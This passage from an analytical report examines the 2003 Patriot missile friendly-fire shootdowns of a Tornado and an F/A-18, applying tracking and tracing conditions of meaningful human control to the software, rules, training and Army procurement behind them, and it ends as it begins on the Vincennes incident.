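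So the first conditional fails while the second probably holds, and the broad criteria help to explain both results. Such criteria are less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to include something else. The Board did not say whether tighter criteria, based on Iraq's own weapons, would have excluded the Tornado's descent, so they might not have saved the aircraft.

The Board's remark about delay complicates this verdict. If the software would soon have corrected the label, the label was provisional, and a system that waited for the correction might have satisfied the first conditional. The tracking condition covers procedures as well as software, so the failure lay in combining a provisional label with a doctrine of firing early.

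If the object had been a missile, every second of waiting would have reduced the chance of intercepting it. Whether the crew should have waited therefore depends on how long the software needed to reclassify the object, and the published summary doesn't include that figure. A ten-second wait would have added little risk. If reclassifying the object had taken longer than the minute they thought they had, waiting would have meant letting a real missile hit them.

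Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because the IFF problems left crews with too little time and information to overrule the system. This is persuasive about overruling the system, since the crew had no way to prove the label wrong. But to hold fire for a few seconds, they only needed to think that a false alarm was a real possibility, and their training had given them little reason to think so.

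Scharre lists three safeguards that failed: the software's identification of the target, the IFF query and the human operator. He calls them separate and independent, and argues that the system could have coped with the failure of any one or two. Suppose each fails once in a hundred times. If they are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But the software counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, and the operator had learned to accept the software's conclusion. If one failure always causes the other two, the combined rate is one in a hundred. The real figure must lie between these, since a silent aircraft also needed a missile-like flight path for the software to classify it as a missile. Even so, the three safeguards gave much less protection than three independent ones would have.

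### Self-defence as the reason for firing

A serious reply to this verdict is that the battery did exactly what a human reason required. The crew believed that a missile was about to hit them and fired to protect themselves. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence. Hawley also regards the shot as permissible self-defence by a crew that did what the Army had trained it to do.

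This is a convincing defence of the crew, but it does not show that the system met the tracking condition, because the crew's belief was only a motivating reason. The normative reason was that the aircraft was friendly, which favoured holding fire.

The commanders' reason for deploying the battery supports a better version of the reply. They deployed it to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, and a battery that has lost its radar cannot protect anyone. Letting the crew defend themselves therefore served the commanders' purpose as well as the crew's. This justifies having a self-defence rule, but it does much less to justify this shot, which protected neither the radar nor the troops and killed two members of the coalition that the commanders were trying to defend. The weapon therefore served the proximal reason for firing but worked against the distal one.

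The commanders sent the battery into action without its communications equipment because the troops needed cover. If they had weighed the danger to friendly aircraft and accepted it, the system would still have been tracking their reasons when it shot down the Tornado. McCarthy could not establish whether the battalion had considered misidentification when it let the battery operate alone, but the Board's findings suggest that nobody had weighed the risk. Commanders who had knowingly accepted it would have had good reason to make sure that the Mode 1 codes were loaded and that the return route allowed for Patriot's position, since both would have reduced the danger without weakening the defence against ballistic missiles.

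The system therefore failed the tracking condition with respect to reasons as well as facts. The best reason for holding fire was that the aircraft was friendly. The crew could have learned this from a transponder reply or a data link, but neither was working.

### Software, rules, aircraft or airspace

The Board did not rank its eight factors, but it was more confident about some remedies than others.

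| What might have been different | What the Board thought would have followed |
|---|---|
| The transponder answers the Mode 4 query | No missile label and no shot |
| The crew delays firing | The software probably reclassifies the aircraft |
| The crew has a wider view of the airspace | They are more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| The battery has the Mode 1 codes | The accident is less likely |
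| The return procedures allow for Patriot's position | The Tornado might take a different route |
| The criteria or the rules are tighter | No estimate, though it called both contributory factors |

A working transponder is the change most certain to have saved the Tornado, and US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the transponder. But the most certain remedy is not necessarily the best guide to where the system failed, because transponders break, and the designers and commanders of an air-defence system have to expect it. The RAF was responsible for sending up an aircraft whose transponder could fail without warning, but not for a weapon that treated the lack of a reply as evidence of an attack.

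*Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Brookings article by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, goes too far the other way by suggesting that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown. If one correct reply would have prevented it, the software was necessary but not sufficient.

Most of the failure came from the combination of the software and the rules. The software used broad criteria to classify the Tornado on thin evidence, and the rules allowed the crew to fire on that classification alone. The broad criteria would have been much less dangerous if the rules had required a second piece of evidence before firing, and a more reliable classification would have made the permissive rules safer. The training made this worse by discouraging the crew from waiting, which was the one thing they could still have done.

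The airspace plan contributed less to the error, but it may have been the easiest part to change, since rerouting returning aircraft would have needed no new software and no extra time for the crew. Rerouting could not have removed the danger altogether. As McCarthy points out, friendly aircraft have to fly within range of the missiles if both are to do their jobs in the same area, so planners could only reduce how often a descending aircraft looked like an attack.

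## The F-16 and F/A-18 incidents of March and April 2003

### The F-16 near Najaf

After the loss of the Tornado, coalition pilots had reason to fear Patriot. Benjamin Lambeth, an air-power analyst quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reported that Patriot radars locked onto the aircraft of more than a few of them. To break the lock, these pilots dropped chaff to confuse the radar, manoeuvred hard and radioed the radar planes overhead.

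About 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, an F-16 pilot knocked out a Patriot radar with an anti-radiation missile after it locked on to his aircraft. A lock-on warns a pilot that somebody may be about to shoot, but not which side they are on. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's director of operational testing, suggested that the pilot may have taken the radar for an Iraqi one and thought he had done the right thing. In Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), a US defence official attributed the crew's escape to the radar's distance from the rest of the battery. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that the Dallas television reporter Robert Riggs was with the battery, and that the people there thought at first that Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

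Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the system then misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to stop a launch. But the article gives no source for this, and it misdates the Tornado's loss and miscounts the dead airmen, so it is weak evidence.

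Sources also differ on the date. According to Fox News, US Central Command told reporters on Tuesday 25 March that the attack had happened on Monday, 24 March, and the official in Dawn's report agreed. CBS News gives 25 March, and Ding's *Machine Failing* implies the same date by putting the attack two days after 23 March. But CBS News also counts nine days from the F-16 incident to the loss of the F/A-18 on 2 April, which implies 24 March. The later date probably comes from the day the news broke.

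### Bringing the launchers to ready

After the Tornado, commanders changed how Patriot batteries operated. According to Hawley, batteries could stay in automatic mode but had to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target first. Whether the arrangement provided one depended on the mode the battery was in:

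| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

In automatic mode, with a target already on the screen, making the launchers ready is therefore the decision to fire.

Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. Central Command said he was lost at about 11:30 p.m. on Wednesday 2 April, according to Space Daily. The fullest account of what happened on the ground is in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Riggs had travelled with the battalion involved but left before that night, and relied on unnamed sources for the account. Intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect missiles with chemical warheads in the area, and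 its crews were on high alert.

According to Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, one battery first reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and nearby troops. Each report made the other units more confident that they were all detecting the same missile.

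Riggs identifies the battery that appeared to be under attack as Echo Battery. Its screen showed a launch point inside Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position, and the symbol looked more credible than any false alarm the crew had seen. The operators could have opened another display to check whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but they had only seconds.

The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the battalion's command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or forgot under pressure that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. White radioed the other pilot that he could see the missiles, and when he turned, they turned with him. Navy officials told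 his father that it was probably over within four seconds. Echo's screen showed a missile destroyed, and the crew celebrated.

The Washington Post gives a different version of the order, reporting from the official summary that the command post ordered two missiles launched, which suggests a deliberate decision to fire. Hawley's version is more likely to be right, because he took part in the Army's later study. Riggs had also reported in February 2004, from separate sources, that an officer ordered Echo to bring its launchers up, which set off an automatic launch. The official summary may describe the order by its effect. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director.

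### An aircraft with the wrong label, or a missile that was never there

Investigators agree that there was no Iraqi missile, but they disagree about what the crews were looking at. One account is that the software opened a radar track on White's jet and gave it a missile's symbol, much as it had done with the Tornado. The Defense Science Board described both shootdowns as firings at aircraft that the system had classified as missiles. According to Central Command's summary, the command post designated the jet's flight path as a missile's. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had designed and tested the system around its operators, also describes the F/A-18 as "misclassified".

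Ten years later Hawley said instead that the crew had fired at a false radar track, which the Army afterwards attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own radar seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by hitting it. It flew towards where the supposed ballistic missile should have been, searched, and found White's jet, so on this account the software had not misidentified the F/A-18.

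Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, worked out how such interference could arise. A radar finds an object's distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. If a second Patriot radar is working nearby in the same mode, its pulse can bounce off the same aircraft and reach the first radar at a slightly different moment. The first radar's computer can take this for an echo of its own pulse and open a false radar track beyond the aircraft. The diagrams in Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, give the extra length of path as

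dL = c·dt + dR

where c is the speed of light, dt is the delay between the two radars' pulses, and dR is the difference between the distances the pulses travel. A radar halves the round trip to get a distance, so the ghost appears dL/2 too far away.

Postol's example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so if dR is small, the ghost appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. For illustration, a jet 15 kilometres from the radar at a height of 9 kilometres would have a ghost 30 kilometres away on the same line and therefore about 18 kilometres up, where few aircraft fly. Any movement of the jet across that line would look twice as fast. If the delay also changes from pulse to pulse, the ghost appears to move along the line as well. Postol calculated that at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent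 would closely match those of a ballistic missile.

The conditions for this were common in 2003. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, and John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org argued in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together. In the same article, Postol pointed out that two interceptors fired at friendly aircraft had made large course corrections to reach them. He took this as a sign of a second fault, in how the interceptors locked on.

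The course corrections fit Hawley's later account well, since an interceptor aimed at a ghost would have to turn to hit a real aircraft some distance away. But they don't rule out the other account. If the software had labelled the jet itself as a ballistic missile, it would have sent the interceptor to a point on a missile's falling path, and the interceptor would also have had to turn to hit the jet.

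Postol's mechanism partly reconciles the two accounts, because the jet's own reflection creates the ghost. The Defense Science Board would then be right that a friendly aircraft produced the missile symbol, and Hawley would be right that the symbol did not mark the aircraft's position. But the mechanism does not easily explain why two batteries agreed. Each radar places its ghost on its own line of sight, so batteries in different places should have had ghosts in different places. For both to report one missile, the software or the people comparing the reports must have matched radar tracks that did not belong together. This is possible, since the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists better correlation of airborne objects among the Army's later improvements.

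Public evidence will probably not settle the question. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and the Defense Science Board wrote that investigators of the friendly-fire incidents often had too little data to establish exact causes. Hawley's later account is the more convincing of the two because he had studied the classified inquiry reports, and because a false radar track would explain how experienced crews mistook a jet for something several times faster, which Central Command left unexplained.

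What might have saved White depends on the answer. If the software had marked his jet as a missile, the extra display would have shown an aircraft's speed, and a few more seconds might have been enough to save him. If the crew were looking at one of Postol's ghosts, the display could have shown a missile's speed, and only information from outside the radar would have helped.

### Ready to fire and firing

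No official inquiry applied the tracking condition to the F/A-18 shootdown, so the verdict is again this report's own application of it. Whichever account of the cause is correct, the system violated Nozick's first conditional, because there was no missile and the crew believed there was one.

Scharre thought the circumstances were probably too rare to repeat, but Riggs's reporting suggests otherwise. While the other F/A-18 was still in the air, its symbol on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, also changed from "unknown" to ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot survived. The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, which were probably friendly aircraft. Echo had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system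 and held back. Riggs wrote that crews saw hundreds of false missile tracks during the war.

Patriot came much closer to satisfying the second conditional. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, another six Iraqi missiles were heading for places where they would do no harm, and crews let them fall. Patriot therefore recognised real missiles very well and could identify the harmless ones, but its weakness was that it also reported missiles that did not exist.

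The failure to follow human reasons went further than in the Tornado's case. The crew that shot down the Tornado meant to fire, so the weapon at least followed their motivating reason. The tactical director on 2 April meant only to prepare to fire, so if Hawley is right about the order, the system did not follow even the director's motivating reason and fails on both readings that Veluwenkamp distinguishes. It also defeated the purpose of the commanders above the director, who had put the launchers on standby so that somebody would check a target before the system fired.

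Automatic mode is supposed to fire at a ballistic missile once a launcher is ready. Designers' reasons can count under the 2018 theory, and their reason here was to stop ballistic missiles. Even if the system worked as designed, shooting down a Navy jet did not serve that reason. The director also could not have knowingly used the mode to pursue it without remembering that the mode was switched on.

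A better objection is that the command post may have ordered a launch, as the official summary says. The weapon would then have carried out a mistaken human decision, much as in the Tornado case. The system would still have failed to track the facts and the normative reason to hold fire, but it would not have turned a preparatory order into a shot. The conclusion that the weapon acted against its commander's intention therefore depends on Hawley and on Riggs's sources.

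Alpha Battery's restraint complicates the analysis because the tracking condition covers people as well as software. Alpha's officers checked the data despite their orders, so the system as a whole did respond to the facts in that engagement. But Alpha could wait because it was further to the rear, whereas Echo's screen showed a missile about to land on its crew. The procedures gave Alpha no more protection against a false alarm than they gave Echo, so a pilot's survival depended on which battery he was near.

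### Two of eleven, or three of twelve

Published figures for Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 differ. Hawley counts eleven engagements by US batteries, nine against real missiles and two against coalition aircraft, a rate of 18%. CBS News and Ding count twelve engagements, three of them against friendly aircraft, a rate of 25%.

The F-16 accounts for the difference. Patriot's radar locked onto it, but only the F-16's pilot fired a missile. If an engagement requires a Patriot launch, the F-16 should be excluded and the figure is two of eleven. If a lock-on is enough, the other aircraft that Lambeth describes should count too, and the total would be well above twelve. The Defense Science Board avoids the problem by counting friendly-fire incidents.

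Eighteen percent is therefore the better figure, but it is a poor measure of Patriot itself, because it also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 98 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2%.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be reliable enough for its purpose but do not set a figure. The war's totals give a way to work one out. Suppose that a system engages every real missile, M of them, and wrongly engages a friendly aircraft on a fraction f of N sorties. The share of its engagements that are mistakes is then

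fN / (fN + M)

The results below are for 41,000 sorties and nine missiles. Only the middle row uses the war's actual number of mistakes, and the other two are illustrations.

| Mistaken engagements per million sorties | Expected in 41,000 sorties | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one in 10,000) | 4.1 | 31% |
| 49 (the two shootdowns) | 2 | 18% |
| 2.2 | 0.09 | 1% |

Even with an error rate of one in 10,000 sorties, Patriot would have engaged about four friendly aircraft along with nine real missiles. Keeping mistakes to 1% of engagements would have required an error rate of about two per million sorties, 1/22 of Patriot's actual rate.

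Counting by sortie may understate the difficulty, because one aircraft could pass several batteries, and each pass gave the system another chance to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If all 60 batteries had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and the 1% standard would have allowed one mistake in 27 million. The real number was lower, since no aircraft flew past every battery.

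None of this proves that 1% is the right standard. A ballistic missile that gets through can kill far more people than a mistaken engagement. Riggs reports that Army commanders credited Patriot's first interception of the war with protecting 4,000 soldiers and a hundred helicopters. If the only alternative had been to leave those troops undefended, a commander might reasonably have accepted two shootdowns. But the standby rule shows that commanders saw another option, which was to accept a delay in every engagement to avoid losing another aircraft.

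The acceptable error rate also depends on the size of the attack. Against 400 missiles and the same 41,000 sorties, an error rate of one in 10,000 would still produce four mistaken engagements, but these would be only about 1% of all engagements. The same software could therefore be tolerable in a mass attack but far too dangerous in the 2003 war.

Showing that a system meets such a standard is harder, and the 2018 paper requires the system to respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". By a common statistical rule, if no error occurs in n trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below 2.2 per million, testers would need about 1.4 million sorties without a mistaken engagement, some 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole war. No test programme could do that with real aircraft, and simulations would be only as good as the designers'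 knowledge of what can go wrong, including interference between radars.

An independent check makes the task much easier. If the check caught 99 of every 100 false alarms, the software could make about 220 mistakes per million sorties and the whole system would still meet the 1% standard. Testers could demonstrate that software error rate with about 14,000 error-free sorties. They would have to test the check separately, and it would have to use information other than the radar track that had misled the software. On 2 April the director's order started the launch before Echo's crew could make any check.

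## Who knew Patriot's weaknesses before 2003

No official inquiry into the two shootdowns asked whether Patriot met the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who could both understand the weapon and see that they might have to answer for it. The answers here apply the condition to what the inquiries and the Army's own researchers found. Much of the evidence predates the war because several of the faults that mattered in 2003 had appeared years earlier.

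### A mode the Army first advised against

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 as a defence against aircraft. According to Hawley, Patriot included Safeguard's automatic mode because the control logic was available and a mostly automatic system might be useful in some Cold War situations.

Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service. *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators* (Hawley, Howard and Martellaro, 1982) describes a method developed in that period for measuring how well operators performed. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred operating mode. Hawley says the studies supported the opposite view, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly when the targets were aircraft. In its guidance for the first batteries, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

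So in 1984 somebody in the Army understood this weakness and had the authority to act on it. Whoever issued the guidance is a good candidate for the person the tracing condition requires, at least for Patriot as it was then.

Ballistic missiles changed the Army's view. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. No crew shot down a friendly aircraft in that war, but Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. Postol and others disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army left the war very confident in the system.

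The early studies advised against using automatic mode on aircraft. In 2003 batteries used it on ballistic missiles, which suit it much better, so the Army could argue that it hadn't ignored the warning. But that argument holds only if the software could tell missiles from aircraft, because the early guidance offered no protection if it couldn't.

The 1991 war also showed that knowledge of a fault could fail to reach the people who needed it. In the last days of the war, a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after Patriot failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* explains that a timing error in the software made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long.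 A crew that knew about the fault could have restarted the computer.

### Hawley's warnings

In 1992 Hawley was working on a research project at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air defence school, and reading psychological research on people who supervise automatic machines. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley says he urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, without success, and wrote a paper to focus the discussion. He did not publish it at the time. After the shootdowns he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

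This testimony comes from the paper's own author, and the version the Army eventually published can't be used to confirm it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) discusses the 2003 war and cites research from 1997 and 2002, so readers can't tell which passages date from 1992.

The Army Research Institute published better evidence in June 1994, in a research note titled *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*. Hawley (1994) warned that operators who hand tasks to a computer lose track of the situation, react slowly to unusual events, and gradually lose the skills they would need to step in. Hawley also observed that the military trained people for automated systems in much the same way as for the manual ones they replaced, and that much of Patriot's decision logic was hidden from operators in its software.

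Two passages in Hawley's note closely match the 2003 shootdowns. In the first, he wrote that Patriot operators in semi-automatic mode stayed involved by making keyboard entries and switch actions in response to the machine's decisions, but he doubted that this gave them a meaningful role. Positive control, he wrote, meant much more than "perfunctory participation". The crew that shot down the Tornado was reportedly in semi-automatic mode. In the second, he cited another researcher's observation that operators easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in. This is one of his two explanations for the tactical director's order on 2 April.

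But the note never mentions friendly fire or the software misidentifying aircraft as missiles. An officer who read it in 1994 would have learned that crews were likely to be bad at catching the software's mistakes, but not which mistakes to expect.

Hawley proposed letting crews choose the level of automation separately for each task. They might, for example, identify objects themselves and leave the engagement to the computer. He planned to test such arrangements on a simulator, but the contract ended for lack of funds before the simulator was complete. The institute distributed the note only through government archives of technical reports, so it probably reached few people outside the field.

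### What tests and exercises had shown

In a review of Patriot's development, Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the software mislabelling radar tracks. The software later made one of these errors with the Tornado, and according to *Machine Failing* the Army had neither corrected it nor told operators about it in training.

The developers looked for technical fixes for the problem, including artificial intelligence and ways to recognise an aircraft without a transponder's reply. Meanwhile the programme assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Crews would have needed to know which labels to doubt, and Hawley says that the Army let them go on believing the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

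Exercises had also exposed the weakness of IFF. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4's poor performance in the war was no great surprise, since the problem had appeared in many training exercises, and that the board was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly. *Machine Failing* describes this as a fault in technology that Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, had developed. The board's summary describes a shortfall in American combat identification that went beyond Patriot. If the board is right, neither Raytheon nor the Army could have fixed the problem alone.

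Friendly transponders often failed to answer, and Patriot's software counted a missing reply as a sign of a missile. Together, these facts put a Tornado at risk if its transponder did not answer. Many people in several services could have learned the first fact from exercises, while the second mainly concerned those who worked on the software. The public record does not show that anyone connected the two before the war.

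### How the findings got lost

The Army's process for buying Patriot made it hard to act on what users and testers found. In 1985 Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software, and work on the next version began in 1986. Like most American military purchases of the time, these upgrades followed a fixed sequence in which the Army set the requirements, the contractor built to them, and formal tests came near the end. Hawley calls this an "irreversible waterfall", because by the time soldiers tried the product, there was little time or money left to redesign it.

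*Machine Failing*, which argues that such purchasing causes military accidents, gives two examples from Patriot. In a 2022 interview, Hawley recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. In the 1980s the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Army had thought it necessary to go ahead with production despite major problems found in tests.

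The Army's MANPRINT programme, which began in the mid-1980s to fit equipment to the people who use it, had staff whose job was to notice problems between soldiers and machines. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of its Patriot assessments and found that they dealt mostly with controls, display symbols and user questionnaires. They never discussed whether operators could still supervise the system effectively. They also did not mention the Vincennes, although specialists had written widely about that shootdown and the ship's weapon system had a lot in common with Patriot.

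When tests did show operators struggling, the people running the programme usually called it an isolated training issue that somebody could fix later, and mostly nobody did. The rules for a 2006 test of a Patriot upgrade suggest why this label was convenient. The programme's managers had to submit a plan to correct any equipment fault the test found. Evaluators could report training faults to the commands responsible, but those commands did not have to reply. If the same rules applied before 2003, calling a problem a training issue meant that nobody had to respond to it.

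### Crews trained to trust the software

According to Hawley, the Army reduced the experience of its Patriot crews and the amount of training they received after 1991, though he gives no figures. He also writes in his 2007 review that the Army's usual way of assigning people put inexperienced soldiers into key posts in the batteries' control stations and the battalions' command posts.

One reason for limiting training was that Patriot's developers expected automation to remove many of the human errors of earlier systems and make crews easier to train. Hawley argues that automation makes crews harder to train, because an operator who steps in only when the computer is wrong has to understand how it reaches its decisions, and gets little practice at overruling it. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

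The little training soldiers received was mainly meant to qualify them to join a crew. Instructors taught them to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine. Repetition works for moving a launcher, where the steps are always the same, but it doesn't teach soldiers to recognise the unusual case in which the routine will kill a friendly pilot. The Army's board of inquiry later called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

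Air-defence weapons were formally required to be under "positive human control", but according to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the term, and officials were content to say that Patriot complied if there was a person at the console. The Army could therefore meet the requirement without anyone checking what that person knew.

### Who understood, and who would answer

The table shows how far each group met the two parts of the tracing condition. The right-hand column is mostly inferred from people's duties, because the inquiries' published findings contain little about what those people felt responsible for.

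| Role | Did they understand the limits? | Did they see that they would have to answer for the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers, at Raytheon and in the Army | Largely. They kept looking for technical cures for wrong labels | Little sign of it. The programme relied on crews to catch errors |
| Testers | Yes, about wrong labels, but they never checked whether crews could catch them | Little sign of it beyond reporting what they found |
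| Senior Army leaders | Apparently not, though they could have asked for the test results | Yes, as part of command |
| Trainers | Probably not. They taught crews to trust the system | For the training, but probably not for any particular shot |
| Battalion tactical director (F/A-18 only) | Not fully. The director did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode | Yes |
| Battery crews | The Tornado's crew did not. The crew at Echo Battery had seen false alarms | Yes, but mainly for following their rules and training |
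| Researchers such as Hawley | Yes, about crews' ability to supervise the system | No. They had no authority over the weapon |

### The case for a responsibility gap

No group in the table clearly meets both parts of the tracing condition. The designers and testers knew most about the software's errors but left crews to deal with them. The commanders and crews had to answer for what the weapon did, but they trusted it more than the tests justified. Hawley came close to understanding the whole problem, but he was a researcher, and nobody would have held him responsible for a launch.

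This closely resembles the responsibility gap in the 2018 paper, where the programmers have the knowledge and the commanders accept the responsibility. In the Dhahran failure, too, the specialists knew about the timing error but relied on a guess about how crews would behave, and the crews did not know that their behaviour mattered.

In the 2018 paper's scenario, the two groups make wrong assumptions about each other and nobody tries to correct them. With Patriot, Hawley did try, and the Army's own tests had produced the relevant facts. But the people who knew about the weaknesses and the people responsible for dealing with them were in different Army offices, and no procedure required them to share information.

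Evidence from after the shootdowns also suggests that this knowledge had not reached senior commanders. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews vigilant through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had been working on that problem at the same base 12 years earlier. Even the specialist on the investigating team was surprised to learn that the paper dated from 1992.

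The argument's weak point is the right-hand column of the table. Engineers at Raytheon may have felt responsible for a weapon that could kill friendly pilots, but there is little public evidence of what they thought. Hawley, the main witness to the developers' attitudes, worked for the Army and its research contractors, not for Raytheon. One engineer or test officer who knew about the wrong labels and expected to answer for them would satisfy the tracing condition.

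### The case that senior officers could have known

The tracing condition is satisfied if somebody was merely in a position to understand the system, so the Army's senior air defence officers are strong candidates. The Army had run the tests that found Patriot labelling aircraft as missiles, and had once told units not to use the automatic mode. Exercises had shown that IFF was unreliable, and 28 soldiers had died in 1991 because of a Patriot fault that specialists already knew about.

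It would have been enough for these officers to know that Patriot sometimes labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and that its crews had not learned this. They did not need to read any code. The second part of the condition is even easier to meet, since a general who sends a weapon to war almost certainly knows that people may blame its commanders if it kills their own side.

The findings may not have reached these officers. Hawley writes that users either did not hear about the problem or heard about it and did little. Knowing and doing little would be much worse, but if pilots have a duty to check their equipment beforehand, as the 2018 paper holds, ignorance is a weak excuse for a commander who could have asked what the tests had found.

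The case against these officers rests on warnings that existed before the war. The guidance against automatic mode came with the first batteries in 1984, the research note dates from 1994, and prewar tests had found the exact fault in the Tornado case. Hindsight would be a serious objection if the case rested on the 1992 paper, which hardly anyone had seen, or on Hawley's memories, because any large weapons programme receives many warnings and the one that came true looks obvious after an accident. Hawley admits that his profession is very bad at predicting when such errors will happen and how many there will be, but says it is good at predicting their kind. The tracing condition requires only the second ability, because people must understand a weapon's possible effects, not know the date of an accident.

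Hindsight is a much better defence for the people at the consoles than for the developers, who had 11 years to act on Hawley's warnings but dismissed them. The Army's board said the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the director had only a few seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute according to the RAF inquiry, and less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 review.

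Both conclusions therefore have good evidence behind them, and the choice depends on how strictly one reads "in a position to understand". On the lenient reading, a commander who could have learned about a fault but negligently didn't is enough to satisfy the condition, so the weapon oddly passes because of that negligence. This reading makes sense for assigning blame after a death, as with the drunk driver, but less sense as a test of control, because the condition in the 2018 paper is also meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the accident. Nobody who could have prevented the Tornado's loss seems to have had that motive, because those with the authority to change the training or the rules thought the system was reliable.

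The most defensible verdict on the Tornado shootdown is therefore that the system failed the tracing condition as a test of control, but that some people may still be to blame. Some senior officers probably had a fair chance to learn about the fault and a duty to do so, although the public evidence is too thin to identify them.

The F/A-18 case is different because, between the first shootdown and 2 April, commanders had learned that Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and had therefore ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Whoever gave that order probably met both parts of the condition even on the strict reading, at least for wrong labels. If the cause was interference between radars, the commanders may still not have understood the particular fault that made a missile appear on Echo's screen, and no peacetime test is known to have put 60 batteries close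 together. But their precaution depended on the director knowing that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready, not on anyone knowing the cause of a false alarm. The commanders were in a good position to make sure the director knew this, but there is no evidence that they did.

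## What the Vincennes crew saw and believed

### Inside the combat information centre

The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, commanded the ship in battle from the combat information centre, a room of radar and weapons consoles. The ship's Aegis system combined detections from its radar, its IFF equipment and other ships, and displayed them as symbols on four 42-inch-square screens. A symbol could show a position, a course, a speed and a short typed label such as "F-14", but not an aircraft's altitude as it changed.

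An operator had to select an aircraft's symbol at a console to see its altitude, speed, distance and transponder replies in a small text panel. The radar did not show size, so an Airbus and a fighter looked alike. Operators read the important numbers aloud over shared headphone circuits. Rogers did not usually read his own panel because he thought his operators were better at it. He relied mainly on the air-defence adviser seated to his left, who also had to keep the admiral in Bahrain informed by radio.

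Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's formal investigation, which the U.S. Department of Defense published with comments by his superiors. His team compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis tapes, which held the radar's measurements and a record of the buttons most operators had pressed. The tapes did not cover the consoles of Rogers and the two officers beside him. No one had a recording of the headphone circuits, so the account of what the crew told each other, and when, relies largely on memory.

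### Seven minutes

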